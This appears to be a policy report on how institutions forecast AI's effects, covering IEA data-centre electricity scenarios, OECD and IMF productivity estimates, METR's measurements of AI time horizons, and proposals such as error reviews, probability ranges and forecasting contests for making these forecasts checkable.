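The April 2025 report has a Base Case, which the IEA calls its central projection, and three alternatives. The IEA gives no probabilities for any of them.

| Case | What differs | Data centre use in 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI, fewer bottlenecks | over 1,700 |
| Base | – | about 1,200 |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for AI, more efficient software and hardware | about 970 |
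| Headwinds | Slow adoption, local delays, tight supply | about 700 |

One year of data is not enough to tell whether demand is following the IEA's Base Case or its higher Lift-Off Case. At steady growth rates, the Base Case implies 476 TWh in 2025 and Lift-Off, which triples demand by 2030, implies 498 TWh. The estimate for 2025 is 485 TWh, which is in line with the IEA's projections, as the agency says, but the gap between the two cases is much smaller than the uncertainty about how much electricity data centres use now. The Headwinds Case looks less likely than it did. To keep demand to 700 TWh in 2030, growth would have to fall from 17% to under 8% a year almost immediately, while companies are still increasing their spending.

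Satellite images provide a check that does not depend on the chip industry's forecasts. The IEA uses them to track construction at 93 large AI sites, and JRJ reports that capacity at these sites grew tenfold in two years. The 2026 Outlook counts fewer than 100 AI projects that would together draw 50 GW, about Britain's peak demand. They would use 438 TWh a year at full power, or about 260 TWh at 60% of that, which is half the increase the IEA now projects by 2030. Meeting the projection would therefore require a lot of building beyond these projects, but a plausible amount.

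### Multiplying exposure, adoption and savings

Economists at international organizations also estimate how much AI will add to economic growth. Most multiply the share of work that AI could help with by the share of that work where employers will use it, and then by the cost saving where they do. Including adoption and cost turns an estimate of exposure to AI into a forecast.

*Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), the source of the OECD's main estimate, estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year for ten years to growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Its model also covers trade between industries, but simple multiplication gives almost the same range. The table also includes an estimate from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* by MIT economist Acemoglu (2024).

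| Estimate | Work exposed | Share where AI is used | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 14% | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| OECD, low | 35% | 23% | 30% | 2.4% | 0.24 |
| OECD, high | 50% | 40% | 30% | 6.0% | 0.60 |

The OECD's low estimate is nearly four times Acemoglu's, although both use 23% in the second column. Acemoglu counts fewer tasks as exposed. He also starts from a labour saving of 27%, the average of two experiments that found savings of 40% for writing and 14% for customer service. He then halves that figure because wages are only about half the cost of the work. None of these choices is plainly wrong, but together they determine whether the estimated effect of AI is negligible or important.

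In April 2025 the IMF expected AI to raise world output by about 0.5% a year until 2030, which is at the upper end of estimates. In *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), Cerutti and colleagues at the IMF accounted for each country's readiness to use AI and its access to the technology, and found that rich countries could gain more than twice as much as poor ones.

Unlike the World Bank's broadband estimate, these figures all describe one-time increases in the level of output, spread over some years. The extra growth stops once employers have adopted AI wherever it is profitable, unless AI itself keeps improving.

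Adoption has changed the most since 2024. In OECD surveys, 8.7% of firms used AI in 2023, 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025. At that pace, the share will pass 23% in 2026, whereas the OECD's low estimate assumed adoption would take ten years to reach that level. But the surveys count a firm as a user even if only one department uses AI for one purpose. The estimate depends on the share of exposed work that people actually do with AI, which is certainly lower. The low estimate therefore looks too low, but the size of the error can't be calculated from these surveys.

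Exposure has risen too since the two estimates were made, as both rely on judgements of what language models could do in 2023. The saving per task is the least certain input. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. A follow-up in early 2026 pointed to a speed-up, but METR considered the data unreliable, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. That reluctance suggests the saving has grown, at least for software.

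With the OECD's high figures for exposure and saving, raising adoption to 60% increases the annual gain from 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points. Raising the saving to 40% as well increases it to 1.2. Neither change would be surprising by 2034. The outcome will be hard to score, because productivity growth often varies by a point from one year to the next for other reasons. It is easier to check exposure, adoption and saving every year than to wait for the total gain.

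Drawing on the OECD's work on productivity, the IEA estimated that faster growth from AI would raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4%. Applied to final energy use, that is roughly 4 to 17 exajoules, compared with about 4 exajoules for data centres in the Base Case. The indirect effect through growth could therefore be several times the direct effect of data centres, and it depends on the same three uncertain inputs. The IEA adds that AI could save over 13 exajoules if industry and transport used it widely, which might cancel most of the increase. As with electricity in the 1960s, an error in the economic forecast would carry over into the energy forecast.

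### Scenarios of what AI will be able to do

The productivity estimates largely take AI's abilities as given. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) describes four scenarios for how those abilities might change, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 handles tasks that take people hours. If it continues, AI can do many kinds of professional computer work that take a person about a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people in most or all of the abilities the OECD tracks. The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible and gives no probabilities.

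The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, similarly concludes that progress could plausibly slow, continue or speed up sharply by 2030. It also projects that, if one measured trend continues, AI will be able to reliably do software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. This projection is easier to test than a scenario.

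In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to summarise existing research each year. Its mandate calls for reports that are relevant to policy without prescribing it, and does not require forecasts or probabilities.

The OECD assigns no probabilities to its four scenarios, which range from a stall in AI progress to machines as able as people. Without probabilities, the scenarios can't be proved wrong, and together they cover nearly everything that could happen. A ministry can still use them to check whether its plans would hold up in each case, but it has to judge for itself which scenarios to weigh most when deciding how much to spend on retraining or computing power.

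### What METR's measurements show

The trend in the safety report comes from METR, which times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve of each model's success rate against the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

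METR reported in March 2025, when the longest time horizon of any AI model was about an hour, that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

| Method, from one hour in March 2025 | Horizon in November 2026 (hours) | Log ratio |
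|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | −3.3 |
| Doubling every 7 months, the 2019–2025 trend | 7 | −1.3 |
| Doubling every 4 months, the 2024–2025 trend | 32 | +0.2 |
| Outcome | 27 | |

The seven-month doubling trend was too low by a factor of nearly four after twenty months. The 2010 World Energy Outlook's forecast for solar power took seven years to fall that far behind. But METR had noticed in 2025 that models released since 2024 were improving faster, and extending that shorter trend gives a good forecast. The choice of which period to extrapolate from mattered more than the choice of curve, as it did for mobile data in 2013.

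These figures may be imprecise. METR (2026) reported in January that people had done only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and that it had estimated the times for the rest. The upper bound for one leading model was 2.3 times the central estimate, and the trend depended somewhat on which tasks were included. By METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the best models could do nearly all the tasks, so the 27-hour figure comes from a new and harder set. The outcome in the table therefore does not measure exactly the same thing as the starting point.

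Other evidence supports the faster pace. *WeirdML Time Horizons* measures time horizons on a separate set of machine-learning problems and finds a doubling every 4.8 months, with a range of 3.8 to 5.8. The longest horizon rose from 24 minutes for a 2023 model to about 38 hours for one released in February 2026. A language model estimated how long the tasks take people, so the horizons are rough, but a steady bias in the estimates would not change the doubling time. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described a scenario in which growth returned to the seven-month pace by the end of 2026. METR's November figure shows no sign of that slowdown.

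The larger question is how much these tasks resemble real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI scores much lower when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Software can pass its tests and still be too badly written for a company to use.

### Which scenario 2026 resembles

The safety report's figures are for an 80% success rate, while METR's are for 50%. In METR's 2025 results, the 80% horizon was about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, the best public models now have an 80% horizon of about five hours, which the report's trend gave for 2027. At the current pace, they would reach several working days in the second half of 2027, more than two years ahead of the report's trend. At the old pace of doubling every seven months, they would get there in 2028.

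The OECD's scenarios can be checked in the same way. A working month is about 170 hours, or 2.7 doublings from 27 hours. AI would succeed half the time at month-long software tasks around September 2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or by the middle of 2028 if each takes seven. On software, AI in 2026 is already beyond the level in the scenario where progress stalls, and it is improving faster than in the scenario where progress continues. Its speed is closest to the scenario where progress accelerates.

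That scenario describes AI that is as good as people at nearly everything, including social and physical skills, which METR does not measure. A fast trend in software is weak evidence about nursing or plumbing, but stronger evidence about AI research, which consists largely of writing and testing software. The OECD's accelerating scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development, so the evidence as of late 2026 justifies giving it much more than a one-in-four chance, and giving the stall very little.

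Over the same two years, the length of the longest software task that AI could do grew about 27-fold, while data centres' electricity use grew by 17% a year and the IEA's projection for 2030 rose by about 6%. These growth rates are compatible because models have become much more efficient and chip factories limit what companies can build. Electricity demand is therefore a poor measure of AI's progress, and that progress is a poor basis for forecasting electricity demand.

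### What governments and companies are building

Power companies are already ordering equipment for this demand. Gas turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, and Kauf's slides show 47 GW of gas power projects at American data centre sites. Developers had started clearing land or building at about a fifth of them. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power to serve data centres by 2030. It also expects Southeast Asian governments to rely on coal for longer than it had thought, because of growing demand for cooling and computing. It expects data centres' own emissions to rise by 70% by 2030.

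Much of the planning rests on applications from developers, which are far less reliable than the IEA's projections. In Texas, where record demand was 85 GW, the queue of large customers waiting for a grid connection grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026. Data centres made up about three-quarters of the queue in 2024. If that share still holds, those in the queue would use about 1,500 TWh a year at full load, more than the IEA's Base Case for all data centres worldwide in 2035. Most of this capacity will never be built, because developers apply in several places for the same project and ask for larger connections than they need at first.

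Some governments have responded by restricting connections. The IEA reported in 2024 that some places had paused new data centre contracts after a surge of requests. Others now ask developers for larger payments in advance or connect the projects that are ready first. These rules manage the queue without relying on a forecast. Other policies encourage building. At least 37 American states had tax incentives for data centres by late 2025, and the European Commission aims to triple the EU's capacity within five to seven years. Even if developers completed every project already planned in Europe, capacity would reach only 2.3 times its present level.

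The costs of a wrong forecast fall unevenly. A data centre can open in two or three years, and its owner can leave the servers idle or move the work elsewhere if demand is lower than expected. A power line or a gas plant lasts for decades, and ordinary customers usually pay for it through their bills. Washington State's nuclear bonds in the 1970s also relied on demand forecasts, which proved too high. The IEA's central projection has been steadier than those forecasts, but it is a global figure, and a utility has to plan for its own area, which may be a single county.

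## Ways to make institutional forecasts of AI checkable

The IEA's January 2024 forecast of data centre electricity use was for 2026, so anyone will be able to score it next year. Most institutional figures on AI lack something needed for scoring, such as a date, a fixed definition or a probability. Forecasters in other fields already supply these, and their results suggest how much each helps.

### Reviewing every edition

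The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistics agency of the US Department of Energy, publishes an annual energy outlook for the United States and later scores its accuracy. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* (2015) describes this scoring as yearly. By the *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), the agency was doing it every second year.

For 31 measures, the EIA compares the main projection in every edition since 1994 with the actual figure. If three editions projected 11, 12 and 13 for a year when the actual figure was 10, their errors are 10%, 20% and 30%, and the average error is 20%. This average doesn't show whether the projections were too high or too low, so the EIA also reports the share that were too high. If the projections were unbiased, that share would be about half.

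| Measure | Average error | Projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy consumption | 9% | 81% |
| Electricity sales | 7% | 71% |
| Nuclear generation | 4% | 63% |
| Coal-fired generation | 49% | 98% |
| Solar generation | 46% | 20% |
| Wind generation | 29% | 16% |
| Price of imported crude oil | 46% | 33% |

These errors run in the same direction as the IEA's, with too much coal and too little solar and wind. The EIA attributes them to its main projection's assumption that current laws will stay as they are and tax credits will expire on schedule, whereas Congress has extended the wind and solar credits several times. It also names oil prices and economic growth as the two outside inputs that cause the most error. This explanation is more useful to readers than the IEA's reply that scenarios are not forecasts, because they learn which way to adjust the numbers.

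The review's headline averages mix projections made one year ahead with others made fifteen years ahead, and the EIA does not compare its projections with a simple baseline. Percentage errors are also misleading when the actual value is near zero. The average error for net petroleum imports is 488%, mainly because the United States stopped being a net importer in late 2019.

There is little evidence that reviewing past forecasts improves later ones. The EIA had been comparing its old projections with outcomes for years before it began making large changes to its renewable energy inputs in 2015. Reviews more clearly help readers, who can see the size and direction of the usual error before relying on a new edition.

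The ITU, the World Bank, the OECD and the IEA do not appear to review their technology forecasts in this way on a regular schedule. They came closest when the World Bank scored its borrowers' electricity forecasts in 1972 and 1989, and when the OECD tested its automation scores in 2021.

If the IEA reviewed its data centre figures, it would also need to restate each old projection using the current definition. Otherwise, cryptocurrency mining would account for about two-thirds of the apparent error in the base case for 2026.

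### Ranges built from past errors

A review of past errors also lets planners put a range around the newest projection. The EIA calculates the standard deviation of its errors at each horizon. For electricity sales, it is 1.6% one year into a projection, 4.6% after five years and 12.3% after fifteen.

A range based on the spread of past errors works only if the forecaster also corrects for bias. Ten years into a projection, the standard deviation of the errors for solar generation is just 6%, while the average error is 46%. The old editions' projections were probably all so low that their errors clustered near the floor of −100%. A 6% range around a new projection would have been too narrow.

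Farmer and Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derive a range from a technology's own history and check it against many others. They take y, the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, and assume that it follows a random walk with drift:

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + shock

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change, and the shocks have a standard deviation of K. A lucky or unlucky year shifts every later year too, so errors pile up. The forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The variance of the error is then

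variance = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the brackets comes from the accumulating shocks. The second comes from a small error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with each year forecast. A short history therefore makes long forecasts much less certain.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from past dates, using only six years of data for each. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to twenty years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because years of fast improvement tend to follow one another. They added a correction for this and set its size to match the observed errors.

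Their solar example shows what such a range looks like. In 2013 a solar panel cost $0.82 per watt, after 33 years in which the price had fallen by about 10% a year with a K of 0.15. Their corrected formula gives these forecasts, in 2013 dollars:

| Year | Central forecast, per watt | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.61 to $0.90 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.27 to $0.91 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.12 to $0.77 |
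| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.04 to $0.56 |

The price in 2023 was about $0.23 in the same dollars, so the central forecast was roughly 30% too high and the actual price was well inside the forecast range. That is only one success for one technology, and the wider test makes the method look a little better than it is. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13% a year over the period in their data. A forecaster working in 1970 could not have known which technologies to leave out.

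The 2023 price comes from *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026), which used the same method to test scenarios. It covered about 570 projections of American solar and wind costs in 2040 from 13 integrated assessment models, the large models of energy, economy and climate that feed into the IPCC's reports. For solar, 85% of the scenarios had costs above the median of the statistical forecast, and none fell in the lowest 15% of its distribution. For wind, 38% were above the median, so the scenarios and the forecast roughly agreed.

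The outcome for 2040 is unknown, so this disagreement between two forecasts does not prove the scenarios wrong. But Baumgärtner and Farmer found that most of the solar gap arose because many scenarios started from a current cost that was already too high, which anyone can check now. After they corrected that cost, their median forecast was in line with most of the scenarios. Outdated inputs also explained a little of the IEA's solar error. Institutions could print the starting value and its date beside every projection with almost no effort.

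The wind result also shows the risk of extending a single trend. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year, but the cost of installing and connecting turbines has not fallen in almost three decades. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect wind costs to level off. Similarly, the cost of computing may fall quickly while the cost of reorganizing a company around AI hardly changes.

For AI, the formula is mostly a reason to publish wide ranges. Uncertainty about the drift makes up 13% of the variance of a five-year forecast based on 33 years of history, and half of the variance if there are only five years of history. Technologies that improve faster are also more erratic. DNA sequencing was the fastest in the sample, with costs falling by more than half each year, and a forecast one year ahead would need an 80% range from about a third of the central figure to three times it. According to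 the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling faster than DNA sequencing costs did.

### Probabilities from people and machines

Past forecast errors don't help answer questions such as which of the OECD's four scenarios for AI in 2030 will come true. Forecasters have to judge the probability of each scenario, and those probabilities can be checked with a scoring rule once the outcome is known. The usual rule is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 for the scenario that happened and 0 for the others. A lower score is better.

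Suppose the OECD gave each of its four scenarios 25%, while a rival gave 10% to a stall in progress, 20% to a slowdown, 30% to continued progress and 40% to acceleration. The OECD's Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.75 whichever scenario occurred. The rival's would be 0.50 if progress accelerated and 1.10 if it stalled.

A single result in 2030 would be weak evidence about either forecaster, so the evidence on this practice comes from contests with many short questions. An analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covered about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the forecasts were generally well calibrated in all 12 domains, though some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. That exception matters for an agency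 that wants odds on catastrophes or economic upheaval from AI.

AI systems now compete in these contests. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Metaculus also compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Their lead fell to 0.26 in summer 2026, far too small to distinguish from chance, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). Four of the professionals still ranked above every bot.

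The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, reached a similar conclusion in July in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute last collected their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on adjusting for differences between the questions they and the AI models answered. As recently as October 2025, the best AI was behind the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081 (lower is better), according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

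*The copier line*, a critique of ForecastBench, applies a stricter baseline, which is to copy the prediction-market price that entrants could see on some questions. People on these markets bet on outcomes, and the price works as a probability. Of 527 entrants, 442 did worse than this baseline, and none demonstrably beat it. The critique also found that the superforecasters' published rating fell by 4.7 points in four months because the scale had moved, although their underlying score had not changed.

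Combining forecasts helps, within limits. Petropoulos and colleagues note that the best entries in a large forecasting competition combined several methods, and that combinations gain most when the methods make different mistakes. Averaging the IEA, IMF and OECD figures for AI would add little if they draw on the same market research and exposure scores. The quality of the forecasts being combined also matters. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest trailed the professionals by 12 points, while a team of the ten best trailed by 0.26.

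Most contest questions also close within months. Typical ones this spring were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by March. Skill at these is weak evidence of skill at forecasting employment in 2035. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers do not yet know how well AI forecasters handle conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. The IEA's scenarios are answers to conditional questions, since each starts from a set of policies.

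International organizations could start with quantities that are already measured and ask for the probability that each will exceed a simple baseline. The baselines below extend trends in published figures.

| Quantity | Latest figure | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by data centres | 485 TWh in 2025 | 855 TWh in 2030, at the 12% a year of 2019 to 2024 |
| Share of firms in OECD surveys using AI | 20.2% in 2025 | 32% in 2027, adding as many points a year as since 2023 |
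| Longest software task that public models complete half the time | 27 hours in November 2026 | 90 to 270 hours in November 2027, doubling every 7 or 3.6 months |

The IEA's central projection for 2030, about 1,000 TWh, is higher than the first baseline of 855 TWh. If the agency also gave a probability of exceeding 855 TWh, readers could see how confident it is that the baseline is too low.

The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament* opens its first round this month, with $500,000 in prizes for forecasting the results of social policy trials from the plans researchers wrote beforehand. The World Bank could run a similar contest with trials of AI tutors or AI advice for farmers. The results would arrive within a few years and would test the savings and gains per task that the productivity estimates assume.

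### Whose numbers, and what kind

Better scoring can't fix a forecast if nobody knows where its inputs came from. The EIA publishes its assumptions and discloses that it buys its economic projections from an outside company. Such disclosure matters more for AI forecasts, because the firms that sell the equipment often hold the data, such as figures on server shipments. It lets readers look for a source with no stake in those sales, as the IEA did when it counted construction sites in satellite images.

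Openness about the model matters for the same reason. Göke and colleagues point out that Keepin could critique IIASA's energy model only because he had worked there. When outsiders can't inspect a model, they judge it by reputation. In one study, researchers avoided citing an environmental group's scenario because it would not "look serious", although they did not question its quality.

Legal independence is useful but does not remove bias. By law, the EIA can publish its forecasts without approval from any other US official, yet those forecasts had the same errors on coal and solar as the IEA's. The EIA's errors came partly from its own rule of assuming that current laws stay unchanged, which protection from political interference would not have altered.

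The easiest improvement is to label each figure as a forecast, scenario or target. A checkable version of the IEA's January 2024 figure for data centres would read: "Forecast, January 2024. Data centres, excluding cryptocurrency mining, will use 640 TWh in 2026, with an 80% chance of between 460 and 890." The quantities are the IEA's, minus its estimate for mining, but the 80% is made up for this example because the IEA gave no probability. A scenario would list its assumptions for readers to check, and a target would say whether its publisher expects to meet it, as the Broadband Commission did in 2011.

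Göke and colleagues observe that scenarios commissioned by government agencies are mostly predictive, meaning that they describe the most probable future. If so, many documents labelled as scenarios contain forecasts. Calling them forecasts would expose their publishers to more criticism, which may be why publishers avoid the label.

### Precedents, feedback and politics

Critics of long-range modelling doubt that these methods can work for a technology as new as AI. *Long-term electricity market agent based model validation using genetic algorithm based optimization* (Kell, Forshaw and McGough, 2020) summarizes their argument that, by one strict definition, researchers can validate a model only if the system it describes keeps the same structure over time and produces ample data. Energy systems don't meet these conditions because people change their behaviour and invent things, and AI falls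 even further short.

This is a strong argument against trusting a model's account of 2040, but a weak one against scoring its forecast for 2027. Kell and colleagues limited their own test to five years for this reason. They simulated Britain's electricity market from 2013 to 2018, when coal use fell by 88%, and the results closely matched the real mix of power sources. But they had adjusted the model's price expectations until its 2018 results fitted, so the match shows only that the model can describe the change, not that it would have predicted it. A fair test uses only what was known at the start, as Farmer and Lafond's does.

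The 53 technologies partly make up for the lack of precedents. They show that simple rules can forecast costs with realistic error ranges that account for sudden breaks in trend. They provide little evidence about jobs or productivity, where AI has no comparable set of past cases. For those subjects, the only way to learn how large the errors are is to publish short-range forecasts and compare them with outcomes.

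A published forecast can also change what it describes. Kell and colleagues note that a forecast of something bad may prompt people to prevent it, which makes the forecast wrong but useful. If a warning about job losses leads to retraining that works, it would be unfair to score the warning as a plain error. But publishers could use the same reasoning to excuse any error. As with scenarios, the remedy is to rerun the model with the policies that governments actually adopted. Forecasting outcomes that the publisher can barely influence, such as next year's shipments of AI servers, avoids most of the problem.

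Resistance from member states is harder to overcome. The United States has threatened to leave the IEA over a scenario with no probability attached, and publishing the probability that a member will miss its own climate target would provoke more anger.

Governments accept some published probabilities. The IPCC's member governments approve its summaries line by line, including statements that an outcome is "very likely", which means it has at least a 90% chance. These probabilities mostly concern how the climate responds to emissions, and the IPCC gives none for which emissions path governments will take. By analogy, members might let the OECD publish odds on future AI capabilities long before they allow odds on how many jobs a particular country will lose.

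An organization could also print probabilities from an outside contest beside its own scenarios and state that they are not its view. Getting such probabilities used to be slow and expensive. Alexander says a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and that general-purpose models are only about six months behind specialized forecasting systems. Anyone can now get odds on the OECD's four scenarios from a general-purpose model in minutes, so member governments can't keep probabilities out of the discussion of the OECD's reports, even if they keep them out of the reports themselves. However, these models don't yet have a track record on questions that take four years to answer.
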